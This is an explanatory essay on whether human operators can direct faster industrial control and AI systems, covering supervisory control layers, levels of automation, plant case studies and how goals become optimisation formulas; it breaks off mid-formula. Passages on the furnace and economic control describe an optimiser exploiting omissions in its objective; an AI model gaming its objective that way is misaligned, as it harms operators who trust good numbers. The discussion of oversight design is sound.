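# Hybrid human-machine intelligence in industry and the claim that people can direct faster machines

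## What the claim says and why people find it plausible

Hybrid intelligence means combining people and automated systems so that together they achieve more than either could alone. In industry, the pair might be an operator and the software that controls a chemical plant, a planner and a program that forecasts demand, or an inspector and a camera that sorts good parts from bad. In all these settings, advocates tend to say that machines supply speed while people supply purpose and judgement and stay in charge, even though the machines act faster than they can.

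*Hybrid Intelligence* (Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues, 2019) gives a definition that writers on manufacturing have since borrowed. It sets three conditions. The person and the machine work collectively, so that each one's actions depend on the other's. Together they reach a result that neither could have reached alone. They also keep learning from each other, so that both improve over time. The survey *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) also gives a rival definition, by Akata and colleagues, which puts more weight on extending human abilities instead of replacing people.

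Both definitions make success a condition of hybrid intelligence, so a pairing that does worse than its machine would have done alone does not qualify. There is therefore little point in asking whether hybrid intelligence works, but one can ask whether a given plant or planning office has achieved it.

### A furnace, and the terms for who controls it

In supervisory control, a person sets goals and limits and watches while a machine does the moment-to-moment control. For example, an operator at a steelworks may supervise a reheating furnace, which heats slabs of steel to roughly 1,200 °C before they go to the rolling mill. Ordinary controllers open and close the fuel valves to hold each zone of the furnace at a setpoint, in this case a target temperature. Above them, an optimising system chooses the setpoints to minimise an objective function, a formula that might add the cost of fuel to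 a penalty for every slab that comes out too cold or too hot. Engineers wrote the formula, while the operator sets limits, such as a maximum temperature, and watches.

How much the operator's attention matters depends on one detail of the design. If the optimising system can only propose new setpoints, and nothing changes until the operator accepts them, there is a human in the loop. If the system changes the setpoints by itself and the operator can step in, there is a human on the loop. Stepping in usually means an override, in which the operator replaces the machine's output with a decision of their own. The practical difference shows when the operator does nothing, because they are busy or asleep. With a human in the loop the furnace then carries on with its old setpoints, and with a human on the loop the machine's choice goes through. (Machine-learning researchers also use "human in the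 loop" for people who label data or give feedback while a model is in training. That is a different thing, and Dellermann and colleagues are careful to separate it from hybrid intelligence.)

Two more terms describe results. Augmentation means that the person and machine together do better than the person alone. Synergy means that they do better together than either does alone. If *H* is the person's performance, *M* the machine's and *C* their combined performance, augmentation is *C > H* and synergy is *C > max(H, M)*.

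The difference between augmentation and synergy is easy to miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the operator alone gets 90 slabs in 100 to the right temperature, the optimising system alone gets 97, and the two together get 95. The steelworks has augmentation, because the two together do better than the operator, but no synergy, because the system does better alone. On this measure, the steelworks would do better to run the system without the operator. A company that only compared its output before and after installing the system would see the rise from 90 to 95 but would not find this out, because it would never have measured the system alone.

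### Where the division of labour comes from

In 1960 the American psychologist J.C.R. Licklider published "Man-Computer Symbiosis", and the industrial claim still follows its outline. Tong (2026) recounts in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* that Licklider wanted people to set the goals, form the hypotheses, determine the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work that prepares a decision. He hoped computers would help people formulate problems as well as solve them, and that people and computers could control complex situations together without a rigid, predetermined program.

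Licklider's concern about speed, though, was that computers held people up. Computers of the time could only work through problems that somebody had already formulated in full, and he complained that the battle would be over before a commander who planned this way reached the second step. At the furnace, the person would hold up the machine, a situation that worried the mathematician Norbert Wiener in the same year. Licklider also regarded the partnership as something of an interim arrangement and conceded that machines alone might do most of the thinking in the distant future, which his successors in industry mention less often.

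Two years after Licklider, the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed a different relationship, in which the computer is one component of a system that a person controls. Tong traces a long argument about whether engineers are building colleagues or tools back to this point. *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* belongs on the colleague side, with its mixed teams of people and machines that pursue shared goals. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is firmly on the tool side. He rejects the assumption that more automation must mean less human control, and argues that a good design can have a great deal of both. A digital camera, for instance, automates light metering and image stabilisation but leaves the photographer in control of the picture.

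If Shneiderman is right in general, the industrial claim is well supported. But a camera is an easy case, because the photographer decides when to press the button and can delete a bad picture, whereas a furnace keeps burning whether or not the operator is ready.

### The claim as industry puts it

In June 2026, the World Economic Forum, the Swiss foundation that runs the Davos meetings, published *Human Machine Collaboration in Industrial Operations* (2026), a playbook for manufacturers and supply chains. It says that intelligent systems are taking on tasks that need speed, scale and pattern recognition, while the human contribution is shifting towards judgement, accountability, handling exceptions and governance. In the press release, *New Human-Machine Collaboration Framework to Prepare Industrial Workforce for Intelligent Factories* (2026), Kiva Allgood, a managing director at the Forum,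 said the winning companies are "multiplying human judgment at scale".

According to the same release, the Forum's framework maps more than 80 industrial jobs, and the Forum expects three in four of them to evolve over the next decade. To develop it, the Forum held over 40 consultations with industry leaders, policymakers, academics and workforce experts, ran more than ten workshops and drew on visits to advanced factories. This is a reasonable way to learn what managers expect and which skills they want to hire, but it can't show that a production line supervised by people outperforms an unsupervised one. The framework therefore reads better as a statement of the claim than as support for it. The Forum also publishes case studies of individual companies.

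The World Economic Forum's reasons have also changed. Its *Views from the Manufacturing Front Line* (2023) held that people were essential because full automation was rarely feasible or the most efficient choice. The 2026 playbook opens by observing that fully autonomous production lines already operate in automotive, electronics and semiconductor plants. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since "rarely" allows for some full automation, but the later case for keeping people needs a reason other than what machines can't do.

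In Europe the idea has political backing. Since 2021 the European Commission has promoted a programme called Industry 5.0, named as a successor to Industry 4.0, the earlier push to connect machines and data in factories. The programme's themes are people, sustainability and resilience. *Human-machine cooperation in Industry 5.0*, an article by Roth, a consultant, describes these themes as moving to the centre of operations and repeats the familiar pairing of human intuition with machine precision. A government may well want people at the centre of production for reasons unrelated to output, so the programme reflects political priorities and offers very little evidence about performance.

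*Hybrid Intelligence in Next Generation Manufacturing*, by Piller, Nitsch and van der Aalst, reports on a Delphi study, a method in which a panel of experts rates statements about the future, usually over several rounds. One statement held that in 2030 people and AI-based algorithms would make strategic production decisions "in close interaction". The panel reached consensus on it and gave it a high probability. But "close interaction" arguably includes a manager glancing at a software forecast before approving an investment, and the statement leaves open whether the decisions will be any better.

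Piller and colleagues are stricter in their own analysis, where they distinguish five ways to make a decision:

| Who decides | What speaks for it | Risk or limit |
|---|---|---|
| A person alone | Common sense, ethical judgement, choice of objectives, flexibility | Slow, open to human bias, possibly short of technical knowledge |
| A person, after a machine prepares the information | Machine speed and pattern recognition, with human judgement as a check | People may reject output they find opaque or in breach of norms |
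| A machine, after people supply or select the data | People start the process and control it | Human bias enters through the data, or there is too little data |
| Person and machine together, each adjusting to the other | Both learn over repeated rounds | The machine's patterns shape how people decide in the long term |
| A machine alone | Speed, scale, large volumes of data | Not always feasible, and poor data lead to wrong or biased decisions |

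Piller and colleagues count only the fourth row as hybrid intelligence in their narrow sense, and call the second and third "augmented intelligence". The furnace doesn't qualify yet, but it would if the optimising system learned from the operator's overrides and the operator learned from the system's choices of setpoint. They had seen demonstrations of something similar on single components and workstations, but for whole production systems they describe hybrid intelligence as "more a vision than a reality".

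Trade writing is closer to factory practice and sometimes more candid. The title of Automation World's *Governed Action At Machine Speed*, an article by someone who manages AI projects for large manufacturers, suggests that people govern while machines act quickly. Yet one of the four failure patterns the article lists is a chain of human governance that cannot keep up with the machine's speed.

### Why people expect the pair to do better

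The favourite example is AlphaGo, a program by the company DeepMind that plays the board game Go. It first learned from the moves of human experts, then beat the best players in the world, and its unusual moves changed how professionals play. Dellermann and colleagues take this as a sign of what hybrid intelligence can do, and it does show people and machines learning from each other. But it is weak evidence for synergy, and may even be evidence against it. Piller and colleagues note that the more powerful AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself.

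Better arguments start from what a person at the plant may know. Psychologists who study prediction use the term "broken-leg case" for a situation in which a person rightly departs from a model's output because they know a relevant fact that the model lacks. The term comes from Paul Meehl's example of a formula that might predict very well whether a man goes to the cinema this week. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. The operator has such knowledge when the previous shift mentions that one of the furnace's temperature sensors has read low since a repair, because the optimising system could not detect this from its data.

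Meehl's work only partly supports the claim. Dellermann and colleagues also cite him for the finding that even very simple statistical models beat human experts at prediction under uncertainty. That finding is compatible with his broken-leg example. Experts improve predictions if they depart from the model only when the leg really is broken, but they make predictions worse if they see broken legs everywhere.

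Piller and colleagues also point to situations without precedent, such as the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Algorithms that forecast demand in supply chains failed then because shoppers suddenly bought huge amounts of pasta and toilet paper while travel and work were restricted. More past data would not have helped. The example shows that models can fail, but it is weaker evidence that people do better, because no planner had lived through such a thing either. The planners' advantage was probably only that they knew from the news why the forecast had gone wrong and could stop relying on it.

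Arguments of this kind depend on people being better than machines at some tasks, and that advantage has been shrinking. Dellermann and colleagues wrote in 2019 that AI for complex business problems was mostly still in the laboratory, and that people had flexibility, creativity and common sense. Piller and colleagues drew up a similar list when GPT-3 was OpenAI's latest language model. In May 2026 the World Economic Forum still listed skills that are difficult to automate, but these were now cross-system judgement, contextual problem-solving and the ability to act on incomplete information. Some of these may last, but any list of things machines do badly needs frequent revision. A company that keeps an operator only because machines do the work badly should expect to revisit the decision.

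Two other arguments are less likely to weaken as machines improve. One is that people can change the goal. An optimising system minimises the formula it is given. If the gas supplier asks for a cut in consumption, or an important customer needs steel by tonight, somebody has to decide that the formula now has the wrong weights. Sometimes the formula was wrong from the start. Piller and colleagues describe recruitment software that learns from past careers and then tends to leave women out. The cause may be thin or discriminatory data, but it may also be a poor definition of good performance, which more computing power would not fix.

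The other is accountability. A regulator, a court or an injured worker can demand reasons from a person or a company and can penalise them, but they have no comparable way to penalise an optimising system. This is a strong reason for somebody to be responsible for the furnace, though it isn't by itself a reason to think the furnace will run better.

### The economic argument, for and against

A separate debate concerns which machines are worth building. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, the economist Unger and the computer scientist Narayanan (2026) argue against the assumption that AI has an inner logic that favours automating everything a person can do. They accept that automation is sometimes the right choice, but they think attempts to automate all human labour look technically and economically unpromising, and that commercial incentives and the culture of computer science have still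 drawn too much research in that direction. They write that a small but growing number of businesses have adopted the alternative to automation after automation produced disappointing economic results.

Unger and Narayanan instead want "white box" agents that show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps, so that a person can intervene halfway through a task. They ask the reader to imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding programs had learned to produce finished machine code directly. Programmers would have nothing readable to work with, and such a tool would replace them, whereas today's tools amplify them. Unger and Narayanan also want agents fast enough for real-time exchange, because someone who must wait 20 minutes for each answer is delegating rather than collaborating. Licklider made the same complaint. The furnace operator has the opposite problem, because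 a legible optimising system helps only if the operator has time to read what it shows.

Other economists have made related arguments for years. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) argued that tax systems subsidise equipment and tax labour, which makes it profitable for companies to remove "fallible humans" even where the new machines are not very productive. In "The Turing Trap", Erik Brynjolfsson argues that technology that imitates people is limited to what people already do, while technology that augments people lets them do new things, according to a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, have signed a statement supporting the same position, according to *La IA debe ampliar la economía, no dividirla*, an opinion piece by some of the signatories in El Financiero.

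Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, thinks the distinction between technology that helps workers and technology that automates their work doesn't hold up. Whether a tool raises the demand for workers depends on how much more people buy when the product gets cheaper, which is a fact about the economy rather than the tool. Fertiliser automates no farm task, yet it reduced the demand for farm labour, because people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper. Cash machines automated some of bank tellers' work, but the number of tellers grew because banks opened more branches. The opinion piece in El Financiero also uses the cash machine to show that technology can expand an occupation. The example seems to me to support Tadepalli's argument better, since cash machines expanded the occupation while automating its work.

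The dispute about jobs does not settle the industrial claim, because a tool can make operators more valuable to their employer without any synergy, and a human-machine pair can show synergy even in a shrinking industry.

The case for full automation bears more directly on the claim. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) argues that most organisations use AI to speed up pre-AI workflows, and that the larger change will come when they rebuild those workflows around delegation, machine-to-machine interaction, continuous monitoring and auditable constraints. At the furnace, the optimising system would coordinate directly with the rolling mill's scheduling software, without waiting for an operator to accept each setpoint. People would still write the constraints and audit the results. Rebuilding takes time, a lot of complementary investment and suitable surroundings. McKinsey's *The symbiotic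 enterprise* notes that physical automation has paid off only in tightly controlled settings, where engineers had already removed the variability.

Many plants have an arrangement between the two camps, in which a machine does nearly everything and a person watches. Some advocates of collaboration criticize this arrangement too. In The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI*, the economist David Autor and James Manyika of Google argue that a tool either automates a task or collaborates on it. They say that a tool that is meant to automate a task but falls short is also a bad collaborator, because it interferes with the expertise of the person who has to step in when it fails. Piller and colleagues add that people who only monitor automated systems are often bored or tired, and make mistakes as a result.

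### Three claims in one

The statement that people can direct faster machines bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

One part of the claim is that people can state what they want well enough for a machine to pursue it. Suppose a steelworks furnace is run by an optimising system whose formula counts fuel and slab temperature but leaves out wear on the brick lining. The system could cut the fuel bill for months while shortening the life of the lining, and the operator would see good numbers on the screen throughout. Testing this part of the claim requires comparing what the formula rewards with what the steelworks wanted.

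Another is that people can notice and correct errors in time. When a sensor reads low, the controllers burn more fuel to make up for a shortfall that doesn't exist, and the true temperature climbs. The operator has to notice the problem, identify it, and override the setpoint before the heat damages the steel or the furnace. The test is to compare the time people need with the time the process allows.

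The last is that the person and machine together do better than either would alone. This is called synergy, and testing it requires measuring the person alone, the machine alone, and the pair. Even with a perfect formula and hours to spare, an operator can make the pair fail this test by overriding good setpoints more often than bad ones. The experiments that Tong reviews suggest this worry is justified, since pairs tended to do worse than the AI alone on decision tasks, though better when they created content. Conversely, a furnace crew might show synergy on every ordinary day for years and then face a fault that develops too fast for anyone to reach the controls.

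## How control is divided between operators and automatic systems

Operators have directed processes faster than themselves for decades. On a furnace, automatic controllers adjust the fuel valves every few seconds, while the operator changes a setpoint perhaps a few times an hour. Large plants extend this arrangement into several layers, each of which works more slowly than the layer below and sends it setpoints.

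### The layers of a process plant

Sigurd Skogestad, a chemical engineer at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, drew the usual control hierarchy for the trade magazine Control Global (2011). Feedback loops at the bottom act within seconds, and schedulers at the top work on a scale of weeks. A separate safety shutdown system can stop the process whatever the other layers are doing.

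| Layer | Time scale | What the machine does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety shutdown | As fast as the hazard requires | Stops the process when a measurement crosses a limit | Engineers fix the limits in advance |
| Feedback loops | Seconds | Move valves to hold temperatures, flows, pressures and levels at their setpoints | Operators choose setpoints, or move a valve by hand |
| Model predictive control | Minutes | Predicts how the plant will respond and adjusts the setpoints of the loops | Engineers build the model; operators set limits and switch it on or off |
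| Economic optimisation | An hour to a few days | Calculates the most profitable setpoints | Engineers and managers supply prices and constraints, or do the whole job themselves |
| Planning and scheduling | Days to weeks | Compares production plans | Planners choose what to make, what to buy and when |

A feedback loop compares the measured temperature with the setpoint and moves the fuel valve according to the size of the gap and how long it has lasted. Model predictive control looks further ahead. At each step it uses a model of the plant to work out the effects of possible moves, picks the sequence that keeps the plant close to its targets without violent adjustments, makes the first move, and then starts again with fresh measurements. (Engineers also call this layer "supervisory control", although the supervisor in question is software.)

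The shutdown system has a much simpler job and acts without the operator's approval. At the furnace, it would cut off the fuel if the flame went out. It usually has its own sensors and valves, so a fault in the ordinary controls doesn't disable it too. Interlocks, which often work alongside it, block a step such as start-up until certain conditions are met.

The table makes plants look more automated than they are. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, writes that industrial plants usually have no optimisation layer and that people often make the decisions above the feedback loops manually. Model predictive control became common in refineries and petrochemical plants at the end of the 1980s, but it spread to other process industries much more slowly than its supporters expected.

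### Why a slow layer can direct a fast one

Engineers have a rule for how much slower each layer should be. It rests on the time constant, written τ, which measures how quickly a loop responds to a new setpoint. For a simple loop starting from zero, the measured value after time *t* is

*y* = (1 − e^(−*t*/τ)) × setpoint

After one time constant the loop has covered 63% of the distance to its setpoint, after two 86.5%, after three 95% and after four 98.2%. A control layer that waits four time constants before changing the setpoint again can treat the previous change as complete.

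The same number comes out of a stability calculation. If τ₁ is the time constant of the upper layer and τ₂ that of the lower one, Skogestad shows that the behaviour of the pair depends on the solutions of

τ₁τ₂*s*² + τ₁*s* + 1 = 0

When the solutions are complex numbers, the two layers make each other oscillate. The solutions are real only if τ₁² ≥ 4τ₁τ₂, so τ₁ must be at least four times τ₂. Designers prefer a ratio of τ₁ to τ₂ closer to ten, because equipment changes with use and a lower loop may slow down. At a ratio of three or less, the layers start to interfere with each other.

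Skogestad's rule concerns automatic layers, but an operator who types in setpoints takes the place of one, and being slower than the machine is not a handicap at this layer. In an example with invented numbers, a furnace zone has a time constant of five minutes. An operator who reconsiders the setpoint once an hour gives the loop plenty of time to settle. But if the operator adjusts it every two minutes because the temperature hasn't reached the setpoint yet, the furnace is still responding to the last change, and the adjustments will probably make it less steady.

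This is good support for a modest version of the industrial claim. People can direct faster machines if the machines reliably hold the value people choose, which they can do only while the sensors are accurate.

In principle, a plant with modern computers could replace its layers of control with a single controller that collects every measurement and calculates the best position for every valve at each moment. Skogestad (2011), in *Plant-Wide Control Approach*, thought it safe to assume that nobody would ever do this in a chemical plant of normal size, mainly because simple structures give acceptable control with far less modelling. Academic researchers have since become more interested in merging the layers. If they succeed in practice, people will have fewer places to enter a setpoint.

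### Lists, levels and stages

Control engineers divide work by time scale, whereas psychologists started from what people and machines are good at. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed the strengths of each. According to the list, people were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for long periods, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, calculating, and doing many things at once. Later writers nicknamed the approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at", as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) recounts.

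The World Economic Forum's 2026 playbook still divides industrial work in much this way, except that pattern recognition has moved to the machines' side.

A list gives each task to one party, but plenty of tasks fall somewhere between the two. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles at MIT, proposed ten levels of automation. In the form that later writers usually quote, they are:

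1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
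9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its program calls for it.
10. The computer decides and acts, ignoring the person.

A furnace with a human in the loop is at level 5, and one with a human on the loop is usually at level 6 or 7. The scale is useful, but it implies that more automation always means less human control, an assumption Shneiderman rejects. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

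A single number for the level of automation can't describe a system that automates some parts of a job heavily and others hardly at all. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split the job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can set the level separately for each stage.

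At the furnace, sensors collect nearly all the information, although the operator may also look through a camera or get information from the previous shift. The optimising system does most of the analysis. For example, it has to estimate each slab's internal temperature, because no instrument can measure that while the slab is in the furnace. It then proposes setpoints, which the ordinary controllers apply by moving the valves.

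In this classification, a human in the loop and a human on the loop differ only in how the action is chosen. An operator who must approve every setpoint still relies on the machine's measurements and analysis, so a proposal based on a faulty sensor will look sensible. A company that wants its operators' approval to be a useful check should therefore ask what information they have that the optimising system lacks.

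### The objection that automation changes the job

The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan objected in 1963 to comparing people with machines at all. To compare them on the same task, a designer has to describe the task in terms that also fit a machine. Once the designer has described it that precisely, someone can usually build a machine that does it better, so the list of tasks people do better keeps getting shorter. Jordan preferred to think of people and machines as complementary.

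Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, dispute a different assumption, that a designer can give one task to a machine without changing the person's other tasks. They argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so listing who does what misses its main effects. They think the better question is how to make people and machines "get along together".

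In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. Its satellite receiver had lost the antenna signal and switched to estimating the ship's position from speed and heading, and the autopilot had followed that estimate for more than a day. In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) reconstruct the grounding from the crew's point of view and use it to argue that automation has qualitative consequences for work and safety. The officers were still responsible for navigation, but their job had become checking a machine's position, which calls for different habits from working out the position themselves.

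The furnace operator's job changes in a similar way. Before the optimising system arrived, the operator chose setpoints and learned from the slabs that came out. Now the operator judges the system's setpoints, a task that no list of the old tasks would have included. Bainbridge (1983) had already argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator rather than remove them.

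The objection is persuasive against lists but weaker against the four stages. Parasuraman and colleagues also hold that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, and they want designers to judge each option partly by its effect on the operator's workload, awareness and skills. Dekker and Woods describe what happens better, but Parasuraman and colleagues offer more practical help to a designer who must soon decide whether the furnace software may write its own setpoints.

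Supporters of adaptive automation argue that the division of control does not have to be fixed in advance. The system can take over tasks when the operator is overloaded and return them when the workload drops. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-automation interaction research*, trace the origins of the idea and describe efforts to classify the operator's state. Researchers typically try to infer this state from signals such as heart rate or brain activity.

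Although adaptive automation solves one problem, it requires a person or the system to decide when to switch control, and the operator has to keep track of which tasks the automation is handling. In a report on military command, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan list adaptive automation among ten challenges for human supervisory control.

Plant operators have long been able to take over from automatic control manually. When sudden rain cools the equipment, experienced operators may have to halt the automatic control and change its settings, according to the Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2022). Because the operator chooses when to switch, the change doesn't come as a surprise, but the operator has to notice that it is needed.

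### Two early cases of learning systems in control

Learning systems can be used at several points in the control stack. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes how they can supply setpoints in place of the economic optimisation layer, or the control rule in place of model predictive control. Two projects from 2018 and 2022 show that using learning systems can change the operator's role in very different ways.

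In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced a system that recommended settings for cooling data centres, and managers decided whether to follow the advice. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that energy use in those cooling systems fell by around 40%. Operators also learned from the system, for instance that spreading the cooling load over more equipment saved energy. But they found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work. This is a strong example for Dekker and Woods, because advice meant to help the operators gave them an additional task.

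Google then let the system act. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the cycle:

- Every five minutes the system takes readings from thousands of sensors.
- Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
- The system discards actions in which it has low confidence, and picks those that save the most energy within safety limits defined by the operators.
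- A local control system at the data centre checks the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out.

Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the cooling then returns to conventional rules. The same thing happens automatically if the system breaks a safety limit.

Direct control improved on the historical baseline by 12% at launch and by about 30% nine months later. That is less than the 40% reported when the system advised operators, although the two figures may not share a baseline. Gamble and Gao say they deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings in return for safety. All these figures come from Google, and they don't test for synergy because they are before-and-after comparisons.

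The Yokogawa project used AI for work that conventional automation could not do. At a chemical plant owned by the Japanese company JSR, a distillation column separated two substances with similar boiling points. Operators set some of its valves by hand because they had to keep the liquid at the right level, meet the product specification and use as much waste heat as possible while the weather changed. For 35 days in January and February 2022, an AI system set those valves itself. It had learned on a simulator of the plant through reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a score.

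The preparation took far longer than the trial. The companies first checked the system against past data, including how it would have behaved during problems. They then tested it on live data and checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. They kept the existing interlocks and planned what to do if the AI failed. According to Yokogawa, people basically only had to watch during the trial. After almost a year of further testing, the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system. Yokogawa (2023) reported that it used 40% less steam to maintain the liquid level than manual control had.

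That is a large saving, but the companies measured it themselves at one column, and the comparison is again between the machine and the people it replaced.

In both cases people kept the limits, the monitoring and the right to step in, but gave up the choice of individual actions. Google's cooling can return to automatic rules that worked before, but the JSR column had no such rules, so if the AI fails, somebody presumably has to set the valves by hand again. That person will need a skill that the system has made unnecessary on ordinary days. The JSR case is also a problem for anyone who hopes to reserve for people the difficult tasks that earlier automation left over, since the AI took over those tasks.

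### What AI agents may do in plants in 2025 and 2026

People in industry now use "agent" both for controllers trained for one piece of equipment, like Yokogawa's, and for large language models that can use software tools, but plant owners give the two very different permissions.

AI systems can adjust a plant's valves directly. The Japanese oil company ENEOS (2024) announced that an AI system had been running a crude oil distillation unit at its Kawasaki refinery continuously since January of that year. The system monitors 24 key factors and adjusts 13 valves at the same time, according to Indian Chemical News' *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation of crude oil* (2024). The company's current page, *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, lists a second unit in regular operation and gives the shrinking number of experienced operators as one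 reason for using AI.

At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several of Yokogawa's agents control the unit that removes acid gases. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* describes a careful rollout that began with simulation, introduced the agents one subsection at a time, and connected them to the existing control system with its safety functions intact. The companies' own preliminary figures show that the unit uses 10–15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and needs many fewer manual interventions.

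Language models mostly stay further from the equipment. In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance for operators of critical infrastructure. It places predictive machine learning mainly at the levels that run and monitor the plant, and language models mainly in the business systems above, perhaps working on data exported from the plant. It advises that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, because they can produce plausible but false information. SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* reports that the guidance also recommends human-in-the-loop decisions and failsafes. The guidance describes good practice and does not survey what plants do.

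Commercial products fit the same pattern. In a December release, Emerson (2026) announced language-model agents that help engineers with process simulations and help refinery planners compare plans and crude oil purchases. The agents work under a user's direction, and Emerson doesn't claim that they operate the refinery. TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment* reports that industrial agents coordinate work by routing problems, finding the right technician or flagging a recommendation for review. It also cites a 2026 study of companies that still struggled to verify the agents' output.

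Researchers at the Swedish institute RISE gave AI agents more freedom, letting them monitor a simulated timber dryer, diagnose faults and request actions within set limits. When a moisture sensor began to drift, none of the models identified the fault, no alarm sounded, and the simulated timber was damaged, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn*. The limits on the agents' actions did not prevent the damage. The test covered one fault in one simulator, and newer models or better data about the sensors might change the result.

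Some plants use AI only to warn operators, who still choose what to do. At TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas, a Honeywell assistant forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before the alarms, according to BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI*. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) gives a lead time of 5 to 10 minutes for the pilots at TotalEnergies and Chevron. Five correct forecasts are encouraging, but their value also depends on how many false warnings the assistant gave.

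At its sites in Marl and Antwerp, the chemical company Evonik uses AI models to recommend operating conditions. The models draw on more than a million precalculated simulations, so they can produce recommendations within seconds, and operators review these before adjusting anything. After operators received a dashboard based on the models in late 2024, daily steam use in one distillation process fell by an average of 6%, according to a study by Evonik's researchers summarised in Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and nobody ran the models without the operators. Evonik is now developing automatic transfer of the results to its control systems, so the models may later run without them.

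## How people's goals are put into the machine

Once a controller chooses the individual actions, people influence it mainly through the goal they give it. Business Standard reports that the World Economic Forum's 2026 playbook includes "decisions on what the system should optimise for" in the work that remains for people. But a system can't optimise for a goal such as "good steel at low cost" until someone has turned it into numbers.

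### From a wish to a formula

Suppose the manager of the steelworks wants good steel at low cost, without damage to the furnace. An engineer has to take several steps before the optimising system can pursue this:

1. Choose quantities that the plant can measure or estimate. "Good steel" might become the temperature of each slab as it leaves the furnace, and "low cost" the fuel burned.
2. Give each quantity a weight. If fuel counts in euros and every cold slab counts as 500, the system will burn up to €500 of extra fuel to prevent one cold slab.
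3. Decide what the system may not trade away, and write it as a constraint, such as a maximum temperature of 1,300 °C.
4. Connect the result to the plant. The system calculates the setpoints that give the lowest total, and the feedback loops hold them.

Part of what the manager wants can get lost at each step. For example, the steel's quality also depends on the slab's surface, but the surface won't appear in the formula if no sensor measures it.

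In model predictive control, the formula and the constraints make up one problem. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, give its general form. In slightly simpler notation, the controller looks for the actions that minimise

*V*(*x*ₙ) + ℓ(*x*₀, *u*₀) + ℓ(*x*₁, *u*₁) + … + ℓ(*x*ₙ₋₁, *u*ₙ₋₁)

subject to

*x*₀ = *s*,  *x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ),  *h*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ) ≥ 0  and  *h*ₙ(*x*ₙ) ≥ 0

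The symbols have these meanings:

- *k* counts the steps, and *n* is the number of steps the controller looks ahead, called the horizon.
- *s* is the current state of the plant, such as the temperature of every zone and slab.
- *x*ₖ is the predicted state at step *k*, and *u*ₖ is the planned action at that step.
- *f* is the model, which predicts the next state from the present state and action.
- ℓ is the stage cost, the value of the formula for a single step. It contains the weights.
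- *V* is the terminal cost, an estimate of all the costs that come after the horizon.
- *h* expresses the limits. For the maximum temperature, it would be 1,300 minus the predicted temperature, which is negative only when the furnace is too hot.
- *h*ₙ sets extra limits on the final state, so that the plan doesn't leave the plant in a position it can't safely continue from.

There are two main kinds of stage cost. In tracking control, it penalises distance from a setpoint that a person or a higher control layer has already chosen. In economic control, it measures something the company cares about directly, such as energy, money or yield. Economic control gives the system more freedom to find savings, but also to exploit omissions in the stage cost.

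The choice of horizon also affects the goal. Designers commonly set *V* to zero, so nothing after the horizon counts. A furnace controller with a 24-hour horizon will then not account for damage to the brick lining that takes months to appear, unless someone adds a penalty for wear to the stage cost.

Sometimes no plan satisfies every constraint, for example when the furnace is already too hot. Engineers therefore often replace a strict limit with a penalty for breaking it. If the penalty is high enough, the controller stays within the limit whenever it can and otherwise breaks it as little as possible.

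### Rewards and written instructions

In reinforcement learning, the purpose takes the form of a reward, which is usually the stage cost with its sign reversed. The software learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that makes the expected value of

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

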